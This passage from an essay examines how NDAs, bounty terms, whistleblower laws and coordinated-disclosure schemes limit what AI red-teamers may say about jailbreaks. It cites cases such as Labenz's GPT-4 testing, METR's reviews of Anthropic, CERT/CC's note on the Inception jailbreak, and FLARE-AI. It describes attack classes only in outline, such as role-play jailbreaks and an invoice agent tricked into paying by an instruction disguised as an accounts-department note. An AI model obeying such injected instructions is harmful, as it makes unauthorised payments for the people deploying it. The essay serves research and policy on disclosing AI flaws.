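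Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered, so the first company to receive the jailbreak could warn the others. The participant would have to rely on that company to do so. Researchers who use Anthropic's cyber channel don't have to, because its terms explicitly leave them free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

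### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, spent about two months testing GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, before its release. He described the experience on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, in November 2023. The early model would help with almost anything, including plainly harmful requests, and he found that a later version's safeguards were still easy to get round. He thought the red-teaming effort was too weak for such a powerful model, and OpenAI's staff told him little about their plans for making it safe.

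Labenz consulted a few people he trusted in AI safety, then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of the model but had not tried it. By Labenz's account, the board member later told him of a complaint that he had been indiscreet, and OpenAI removed him from the red team. He made this part of the story public only after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

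This is one man's account of a dispute, and OpenAI may have seen it differently. It does show that a company can enforce confidentiality without going to court, by ending a tester's access. It also shows the risk of asking for advice, because under a typical NDA, telling a trusted friend about an unreleased model is disclosure even if the friend tells nobody else. A board member is part of the company, so raising concerns with one should not count as disclosure, but an outside tester may need advice before deciding whether to approach the board.

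The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 also changed what Labenz and the other testers could say. OpenAI published examples of harmful replies from the early model with the release. A standard exclusion for public information would have let testers discuss those examples, but not the ones OpenAI had left out.

### METR and Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The researchers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but if a company with a veto had many favourable reviews, readers could not tell whether it had blocked others.

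In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

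METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

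METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a related disagreement over Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. From figures in the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A participant in either biology bounty could not publish a correction like that without consent.

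As a result, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the public report contains only the part of its case it was allowed to publish, and that its full case is stronger. He may be right, but outsiders can't check. This was less of a problem with an earlier pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The difference is probably due to the subject, since competitors would want to know how to speed up research.

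Evaluators who work with several developers also have to avoid accidental disclosure. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

If an evaluator denies having access to a new model whenever she lacks it, people will take "no comment" to mean that she has access. She therefore has to decline to answer in both cases. For similar reasons, METR asks its staff to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to some level of ability. They may still discuss specific points supported by public information, such as a published comparison of two companies' models.

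### Six statements for a conference talk

The table lists six things that a red-teamer who has tested a publicly available model might want to say about it at a conference. It compares the two biology bounties with a hypothetical NDA that covers all non-public information she receives or produces, apart from the usual exclusions. "No" means she would need the developer's consent.

| What she wants to say | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's bounty | NDA with the usual exclusions |
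|---|---|---|---|
| She tested a model | Probably yes | Yes, that she took part, but not details of the model | Probably yes, unless the relationship is secret |
| She used a known class of technique | Probably no | No | Unclear |
| She found a flaw and the developer fixed it | No | No | Only if the developer has made this public |
| The flaw affects a rival's model | Probably no | Probably no | Unclear, but yes if she found this out independently |
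| The exact prompt | No | No | No, unless it was already public or she already knew it |
| The developer ignored her report | No | No | Probably no |

The first statement is the safest. Anthropic explicitly allows participants to say that they take part. OpenAI's sentence covers prompts, completions, findings and communications but does not mention participation, though the full contract could still restrict disclosing it.

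A red-teamer bound by a non-disclosure agreement may explain in general how role-play can get a model past its safeguards, which everyone in the audience may already know. But if she says she tried it on a particular model, she reveals a fact that may not be public. If the audience knows she won a bounty, they can infer that role-play worked. She could avoid this by teaching the technique with a published example and leaving out her own test.

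A tester may still have to keep a flaw confidential after the developer fixes it. Anthropic's terms explicitly cover resolved jailbreaks, and OpenAI's cover all findings. Under the hypothetical NDA, the tester could repeat the developer's announcement of the fix but could not add that the fix took four months.

Whether a red-teamer can report the same flaw in a rival's model may depend on where she found it first. If she found it in the rival's public model before the confidential work began, an exclusion for prior knowledge or independent discovery should protect her. If she learned of it during the confidential test and then tried it on the rival's model, the developer could argue that reporting the rival's flaw reveals the confidential result.

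The prompt is the easiest case because both bounties clearly cover it. Even if she could lawfully publish it, she might decide it was too dangerous.

The complaint most likely to embarrass the company is that it ignored her. OpenAI's rule covers communications, which would include her report and any reply. Even if she argued that silence is not a communication, she could hardly describe it without revealing that she had sent a report. Barton-Cooper, who used an ordinary email address instead of a confidential bounty, was able to make this kind of complaint publicly. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, and he and Gleave published the story in August 2026.

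### What no NDA can forbid

A contract cannot lawfully stop someone from giving evidence when a court orders it, and courts generally refuse to enforce an NDA that would conceal a crime from the authorities. Whistleblower laws add protection, but they mostly cover reports to employers and regulators, and few would protect a conference talk.

In the United States, several laws each cover part of the problem. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule. Because the rule refers to individuals, it should also help contractors and bounty participants. Ignoring a jailbreak report is not in itself a securities violation, but it might become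 relevant if, for example, a company misled investors about its safeguards.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Employers are supposed to mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements with staff, contractors and consultants. However, the Act gives immunity from trade-secret claims and does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract.

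California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities, or suitable people within the company, about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might qualify, but the invoice flaw would not. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many in-house red-teamers. It does not give the same protection to independent contractors or bounty participants.

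Federal labour law also lets most private-sector employees discuss their pay and working conditions with one another, even if their contracts forbid it. A staff red-teamer could therefore tell her colleagues about the distress some testing causes, as long as she left out technical secrets. Independent contractors and supervisors do not have this right.

**United Kingdom.** The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, so she may not need to show that the developer broke a law. Disclosures to an employer or the appropriate regulator are the easiest to protect. Public disclosures must meet stricter conditions, including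 that she isn't acting for personal gain and that going public is reasonable in the circumstances.

"Worker" covers more people than "employee", including many agency staff and some contractors. A freelancer who runs her own business and has several clients may fall outside it, and volunteers generally do. A bounty participant has no duty to do any work, so she probably falls outside it too.

**European Union.** The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers the widest range of people. It protects employees, self-employed people, volunteers, trainees and contractors' workers who learn of a breach in a work-related context. Nobody can sign these rights away. The directive covers only certain areas of EU law, but the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A freelance red-teamer who reports a breach of the AI Act should therefore be protected. A bounty participant who does the same work professionally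 has a reasonable case for protection, but a hobbyist's case is weaker.

The directive may even protect a public talk. The speaker must usually have reported the breach to the authorities first and received no appropriate response in time, normally within three months. She may go public sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. But she would still need a breach of EU law to report, and a developer does not necessarily break the law by ignoring a jailbreak. If her contract is with an American company under Californian law, a court might also have to decide which country's rules apply.

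Retaliation against an outsider can be hard to recognise, because the company may just stop inviting her to test its models. The directive counts blacklisting and cancelling a contract early as retaliation. In court, she has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, and the company must prove that it acted for another reason.

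## Whether broad secrecy is justified, and what could replace it

Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities, but a red-teamer who simply wants to tell colleagues how an attack worked depends on what the developer allows. The published rules of the two biology bounties contain little argument for their terms. The case for broad NDAs rests on four premises:

1. Published attacks help people who want to misuse a model.
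2. Fixes take time.
3. Testers see products that the company has not released.
4. Without confidentiality, companies would grant testers less access.

All four are reasons for some secrecy. A permanent ban that covers even fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify, because disclosure would have to stay harmful indefinitely, and general descriptions of a jailbreak would have to be dangerous as well as the exact prompt.

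### Help for attackers

Criminals do use jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Gleave and Barton-Cooper oppose broad NDAs but accept that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

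However, keeping testers' findings secret may not stop attackers from discovering the same flaws. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anthropic describes a similar problem with ordinary software flaws in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), explaining that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company no longer expects such a flaw to stay private for 90 days.

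The comparison with software is inexact. When a flaw affects programs on millions of computers, their owners need to know about it so they can install the fix. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that "defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain". But when a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can repair it, so publishing the attack prompt helps fewer defenders. Rival developers with the same weakness can receive the prompt privately, and other red-teamers can learn much of what they need from a description of the class of technique.

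The first premise therefore justifies a permanent ban on disclosing some details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which remain dangerous after a model has stopped giving them out. A working prompt should stay private at least until every affected developer has dealt with it, and perhaps longer if small changes could make it work again. But the premise gives little reason to forbid a tester from saying that role-play defeated a safeguard last year and that the developer took four months to respond.

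### Fixes that take time

Some developers exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary disclosure programmes. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Google does so because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback tools inside its products instead. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude them.

Jailbreaks are harder to repair than most software flaws because blocking one prompt may leave many variants that still work. A model learns an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and CNAS points out that no model gets it exactly right. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing.

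Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They and Google could both be right, because a developer might be able to block a known class within weeks but never rule out new ones. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) also think machine-learning models present unique challenges, but conclude in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI flaws need a specialised disclosure process.

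If fixes are never quite finished, a tester who has to wait for one may wait forever. A set disclosure date avoids this and doesn't leave the developer to decide when the flaw is fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who reported a jailbreak called Inception, which Anthropic marked as resolved. A few days before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, he tried the same prompts on Claude and they worked again. This is one researcher's account at second hand. If it is right, Anthropic had reason to want the prompts kept private for longer, but customers had reason to want to know that the fix had failed. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty could not have told them without permission.

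Publicity might also speed up repairs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported on dozens of flaws that the company Alt Security had found in software built around a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Five flaws that the researchers had identified publicly had fixes, while many of those they had reported privately did not yet. This is weak evidence that publicity helped, because the researchers may have gone public only once the fixes existed. The time needed for repairs justifies delaying publication, for longer in difficult cases if the contract allows it, but not banning it permanently.

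### Unreleased products

Companies have a strong claim to secrecy about unannounced models, because a tester who described one could tell rivals what it can do and roughly when to expect it. Anthropic once offered up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released, and participants could hardly have discussed their results without revealing something about the system.

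Most of this justification ends when the product is released. It also does not apply to much of the testing that companies keep confidential. In its current biology bounty, Anthropic gives participants free access to a version with safeguards that match those on its latest public model. Participants may have a list of secret test questions, but they are attacking much the same system that customers use.

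Some information remains valuable after release, such as how a classifier works or which weaknesses the next model will probably inherit. A company can protect this without forbidding testers to discuss everything else they saw. The contract could lift the general ban when the product is released and keep a narrower one on internal designs. It would also need a fallback date in case the company never releases the product.

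### Access in return for silence

The fourth premise could justify even a permanent ban on disclosing anything, because it concerns what companies will agree to, regardless of how much harm disclosure would do. If a developer would rather have no outside testing than let testers speak, a red-teamer who accepts total silence might find dangerous flaws that would otherwise remain in the model.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, thinks companies that require NDAs for bounties overlook that testers are doing them a favour. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote her asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment is far from certain. On this view, NDAs deter testers. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was interested in the subject of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that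 signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Other people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. These are anecdotes, and neither company has revealed how many skilled people its NDA has deterred.

Moussouris's objection is strongest when the product is already public, because the tester gets little that an ordinary customer lacks. It is weaker when a developer gives testers an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Even then, METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can grant deep access and still let the evaluator publish its conclusions. But a leak would damage METR's reputation, so a developer might reasonably trust it more than hundreds of individual bounty participants. Nobody has measured how much access companies would withdraw if testers could speak more freely.

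Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that developers have less admirable motives. They argue that current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than the public, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from even acknowledging a report. Both men find jailbreaks, and xAI ignored one of Barton-Cooper's reports, so they are not neutral. But they seem right about bans on revealing how long a fix took, which spare the company embarrassment and do little to hinder attackers once the fix is complete.

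Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep confidential what their special access reveals, since they need companies to grant it. That need would justify a permanent ban on publishing any findings only if companies refused access on less restrictive terms, and METR's agreement suggests that at least one company will accept such terms from an evaluator it trusts.

### Coordinated disclosure since 1988

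In cybersecurity, researchers and companies fought for years over when to publish flaws before they settled on a compromise. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. A case that affects several companies usually goes like this:

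1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to CERT/CC.
2. CERT/CC identifies the companies whose products may have the flaw and notifies them.
3. Everyone keeps the flaw under embargo while the companies work on fixes.
4. CERT/CC publishes an advisory, and the researcher can discuss the finding.

A company can ask for more time, but it cannot suppress the finding indefinitely.

CERT/CC has used this process for jailbreaks too. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques that worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from several companies. CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the note on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, but X had 17. The note names the two people who reported the techniques, lists the affected services and outlines how each technique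 works. The finders could therefore have given a conference talk on all of this the next day, whereas under either biology bounty they would have needed permission.

According to the note, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only company statement it contains is from DeepSeek, which considered the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. One of the two techniques, Inception, is apparently the same one that worked on Claude again in November 2026. Coordination got the warning to the companies and then to the public, but it did not ensure that the fixes lasted.

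Coordinated disclosure is routine for ordinary software, and Anthropic expects other organisations to accept it when Anthropic finds flaws in their products. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90. It will wait another 30 days after a fix is available before sharing full technical details. It will negotiate a longer period when a quick fix is impossible, and keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

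A developer could apply the same terms to its own models. Suppose a red-teamer reports a serious flaw in the invoice agent on 1 March and the developer fixes it on 20 March. She could share the technical details from 19 April. If the developer did nothing, she could make the flaw public on 31 March. If a jailbreak elicits weapons instructions, the contract could still forbid her to publish those instructions.

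Disclosure deadlines can slip. In November 2026, Anthropic admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Many developers have no such deadline for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI companies differ greatly in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI.

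### NDAs that cover only the dangerous details

A company that wants testers to sign an NDA can still limit what it covers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that NDAs for red-teaming programmes keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Testers could describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. The NDA would also let them warn government bodies and any other developer whose models have the same flaw.

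Under such an NDA, the red-teamer who broke the invoice agent could describe the attack to colleagues but could not show them the invoice. She could say that she had disguised an instruction as a note from the accounts department, that the agent paid in three of ten attempts, and that the developer needed five weeks to fix the flaw. She could also say that two rival models had the same flaw, although she might leave out their names until their developers had fixed it.

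A high-level description will sometimes be hard to distinguish from a full prompt, because a single sentence may be enough to reproduce a jailbreak that depends on one simple trick. A contract could give the developer, say, two weeks to object to particular passages, with disputes going to an independent expert. That would be slower than publishing freely, but far quicker than waiting for a company that doesn't have to reply.

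The published rules of the two biology bounties do not contain these limits. The closest precedent is METR's agreement with Anthropic, which covers a single evaluator with unusually deep access. There is no evidence yet that a developer would offer similar terms to every bounty participant.

### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic went further with cyber jailbreaks. At the start of July 2026, when the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5, the company said it would open a programme for reporting these jailbreaks on the bounty platform HackerOne (Quartz, 2026). Participants sign no NDA and only have to coordinate the timing of publication, so a red-teamer could eventually show colleagues the technique itself and explain how the company responded.

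Anthropic had already made similar promises about ordinary software flaws. In the May 2026 terms of its bug bounty, it supported researchers' right to publish and promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each affected organisation. The biology bounty is therefore an exception to Anthropic's general approach.

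Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to pressure from the government, which had just forced Anthropic to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. A more favourable explanation is that someone can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen. This is a good reason to protect biological outputs and prompts more strictly, but not to forbid participants to say that they found a jailbreak and the company fixed it.

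"Coordinating the timing" is also ambiguous. Under the terms of Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before they disclose anything, and the terms set no deadline for giving it. If Anthropic handled cyber jailbreaks the same way, it could delay a talk indefinitely by not answering. The cyber jailbreak programme also launched for only one model, and in August Gleave and Barton-Cooper were still urging other developers to copy it.

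### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Red-teamers who have signed no NDA may still be afraid to speak, because most companies' terms of service forbid the kind of prompts they write. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They also described, based on informal discussions with other testers, how researchers shared findings only with close contacts, delayed publishing the most sensitive results, or chose safer subjects to study.

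"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes legal and technical protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

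In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre set out the conditions researchers would have to meet to qualify for a safe harbour. They would test only models within the agreed scope, report flaws a set time before publishing them, avoid harming users or systems, and respect privacy. A red-teamer who kept to these rules could tell colleagues about the method and the result once that time had passed. But a safe harbour would not release her from any NDA she had signed, so it would help independent researchers more than contractors or bounty participants.

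About 350 researchers signed an open letter in support, but companies have made only limited changes. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. But the company alone decides who has acted in good faith, and jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope, so a jailbreaker cannot safely rely on the promise. In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted guidance against prosecuting good-faith security research. That guidance does not stop a company from suing or closing an account, and its definition covers security flaws, so it is less clear whether it protects someone testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

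### Standard terms for evaluators

Before they begin work, evaluators under contract can ask for the right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, that covers access, conflicts of interest, independence and openness about results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write the standard, has explained how it applies AEF-1 in its own assessments.

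SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. A developer sees each report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological information. If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It discloses who paid for the work, which version of the model it tested and whether its access was adequate.

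An evaluator under these terms could tell colleagues which tests she ran, how the model performed and where her access was limited, but could not reveal hazardous details or the developer's trade secrets. Some disputes would remain, because the same fact may be both unfavourable to the developer and commercially sensitive. METR met this problem when Anthropic redacted evidence about the speed of its own research.

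SecureBio has used the approach and published its own report on GPT-5.5. However, it promises independent reports only where it considers publication appropriate, so outsiders cannot infer anything when it does not publish one. The standard also binds evaluators but not developers, who have to agree to its terms in each contract. An established evaluator can turn down a bad contract more easily than a freelancer can. If enough evaluators insisted on the same terms, freelancers could ask for them as normal practice.

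### A clearing house for AI flaws

All these arrangements leave the finder with a lot of work if a jailbreak affects many companies. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, was an early advocate of a central body to receive red-team results. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have a more detailed plan for an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund the bounties. After a short embargo, the clearing house would help the finder publish with credit. It would also release statistics on how quickly each developer had fixed its models.

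CNAS would give a similar job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and authorise public disclosure. They could handle classified information, which a private clearing house could not easily do. But the government, rather than a company, would then be able to stop red-teamers from publishing. The National Security Agency also collects foreign intelligence, so researchers outside the US might hesitate to send it working attacks.

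The first step towards a clearing house was FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. Its developers first studied 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have had the same flaw. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

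With FLARE-AI, the finder fills in one form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder must report such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing it may be illegal. Six fields are compulsory, and the finder can complete up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. The finder can download the report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the recipients she chooses. By default, the tool keeps no copy.

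One possible recipient is CERT/CC, where specialists will review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also publish a note and assign the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI handles the first part of a clearing house's job and relies on CERT/CC for much of the rest. It does not grade jailbreaks, pay finders or make companies respond.

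A red-teamer who uses FLARE-AI keeps control of her report and can still tell colleagues whatever she was free to tell them before. But the tool does not override an earlier contract, so if she found the jailbreak in one of the biology bounties, sending it to CERT/CC without permission could break her NDA. A clearing house could receive the most serious jailbreaks only if bounty contracts named it as a permitted recipient.

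FLARE-AI has so far attracted more interest than use. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. But at launch it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

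A full clearing house would also be harder to run than a reporting form. It would have to store working attacks, which would make it a target for thieves, and employ enough experts to check what people sent. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said AI-assisted discovery was already increasing the work of checking and repairing ordinary software flaws. Jailbreaks would add to that work, and someone would have to run many of them repeatedly to confirm that they work.

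## What conferences and closed meetings can pass on

Red-teamers can use a reporting form to tell the people who must fix a flaw about it, but the form does little to teach anyone how to find the next one. Many red-teamers still travel to meet one another, even though they can read papers, attack catalogues and published reports without doing so. One reason is that part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Another is that people tell colleagues things they would never publish, although an NDA applies to private conversations as much as to conference talks.

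### Why laser builders had to visit one another

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge among physicists trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had built one could make another of the simplest kind in a few days. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

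Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had sent someone to work there. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

The experts often did not know which details mattered. Collins told Physics Today that the lead from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Visitors saw the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode and built one like it. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working. Experts could also overstate the precision needed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that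 they had to be machined very precisely. One British team found this impossible, but another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team did so with aluminium banister rail.

Unlike a laser, a jailbreak prompt is text, so anyone with a copy can try it without visiting its author. Finding a new one takes more judgement, because the tester has to recognise when a model is close to complying, decide whether to rephrase a request or start again, and work out whether a few successes point to a wider weakness. Collins also warned that the field he studied suited his argument unusually well, because it was too new for physicists to have learned its tricks during their training. AI red-teaming is similarly new, so his findings probably apply to it better than to an older craft.

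### Why rivals trade know-how

Companies sometimes help their competitors. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American minimill firms, which made steel from scrap in small plants. Ten of the firms regularly traded confidential know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained another firm's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The eleventh, Quanex, was included only because other firms had named it as an exception. Von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their trading, but the ten accounts were detailed and very similar.

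These networks often form at conferences, where engineers learn who is good at what. Later, an engineer with a problem phones another, who judges whether the answer is vital to her own employer. If it is useful but not vital, and the caller seems likely to return the favour one day, she helps. A conference can therefore be valuable even if the talks are dull, and much of what it passes on may never appear in the proceedings.

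Von Hippel explained the practice with a small model. Let *R* be the value of a piece of know-how to a firm when a competitor also has it, and let Δ*R* be the extra value of keeping it from that competitor. If two firms each know one thing the other does not, each starts with *R* + Δ*R*. After a swap, each has two pieces of shared know-how, worth 2*R*. Each firm gains *R* − Δ*R*, so both benefit if *R* is greater than Δ*R*.

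In an invented example, two AI companies have each developed a testing method. Each company would gain 10 units of value from receiving the other's method and lose 3 from sharing its own, because sharing gives up some of its lead. If they swap, each gains 10 − 3 = 7.

The red-teamer who would have to make the swap may lose by it. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her employer will catch her breaking her NDA and fire her, and she values her job at 40 in the same units. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2. If a colleague's gratitude and a future favour are worth only 1 to her, she will keep quiet, and both companies will miss a gain of 7.

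Her employer could solve this by telling staff in advance which kinds of methods they may trade. In the minimills, senior managers knew about the trading, set general guidelines and left individual decisions to engineers. The head of a red team could do the same for methods the company owns, but not for information that belongs to a client.

The model includes only the two firms. If a jailbreak leaks after a swap, it may harm people who work for neither, so a trade that profits both can still be a bad idea. The model also implies that trading will stop whenever secrecy becomes more valuable. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they stopped sharing relevant know-how before a competition for an important government contract and resumed afterwards. AI companies may likewise share least just before they release a model, even though a competitor's warning could be most useful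 then.

Even people who agree to meet may hold back. One scientist assured Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A common tactic was to answer visitors' questions without volunteering anything, which worked because the visitors did not know what to ask.

### Five kinds of gathering

What a meeting can pass on depends on who attends and on what the organisers and the speakers' contracts allow.

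| Gathering | Who attends | What people may say | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, such as those at DEF CON | Anyone who turns up or enrols | A good deal about their own attacks, sometimes after a delay | Data, flaw reports and sometimes changes to a product |
| Research conference, such as CAMLIS | Academics and industry researchers | What their employers let them publish | Papers that anyone can cite |
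| Practitioner conference, such as [un]prompted | People who do security work, sometimes by invitation | What employers and clients allow | Slides and recordings, or only contacts and memories |
| Closed workshop, such as CSET's | Invited experts | What contracts allow, often without attribution | A summary that links few remarks to speakers |
| Meeting of government institutes | Officials and invited companies | What governments and companies allow | An agreed statement |

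### Public contests

Contestants can speak more freely than most red-teamers, but organisers first have to persuade companies to take part. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by an organiser of DEF CON's 2023 contest, describes how companies lost interest after ChatGPT's release led to widespread public criticism of chatbots. The organisers' friends at the companies understood the plan, but the lawyers and communications staff did not, and by the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with college students and support from the White House revived the contest. In negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and not to disclose the findings until six months after the event.

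Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models. ITPro Today reported that judges accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Contestants chose which conversations to submit and made only 2,702 submissions, so these percentages are not attack success rates.

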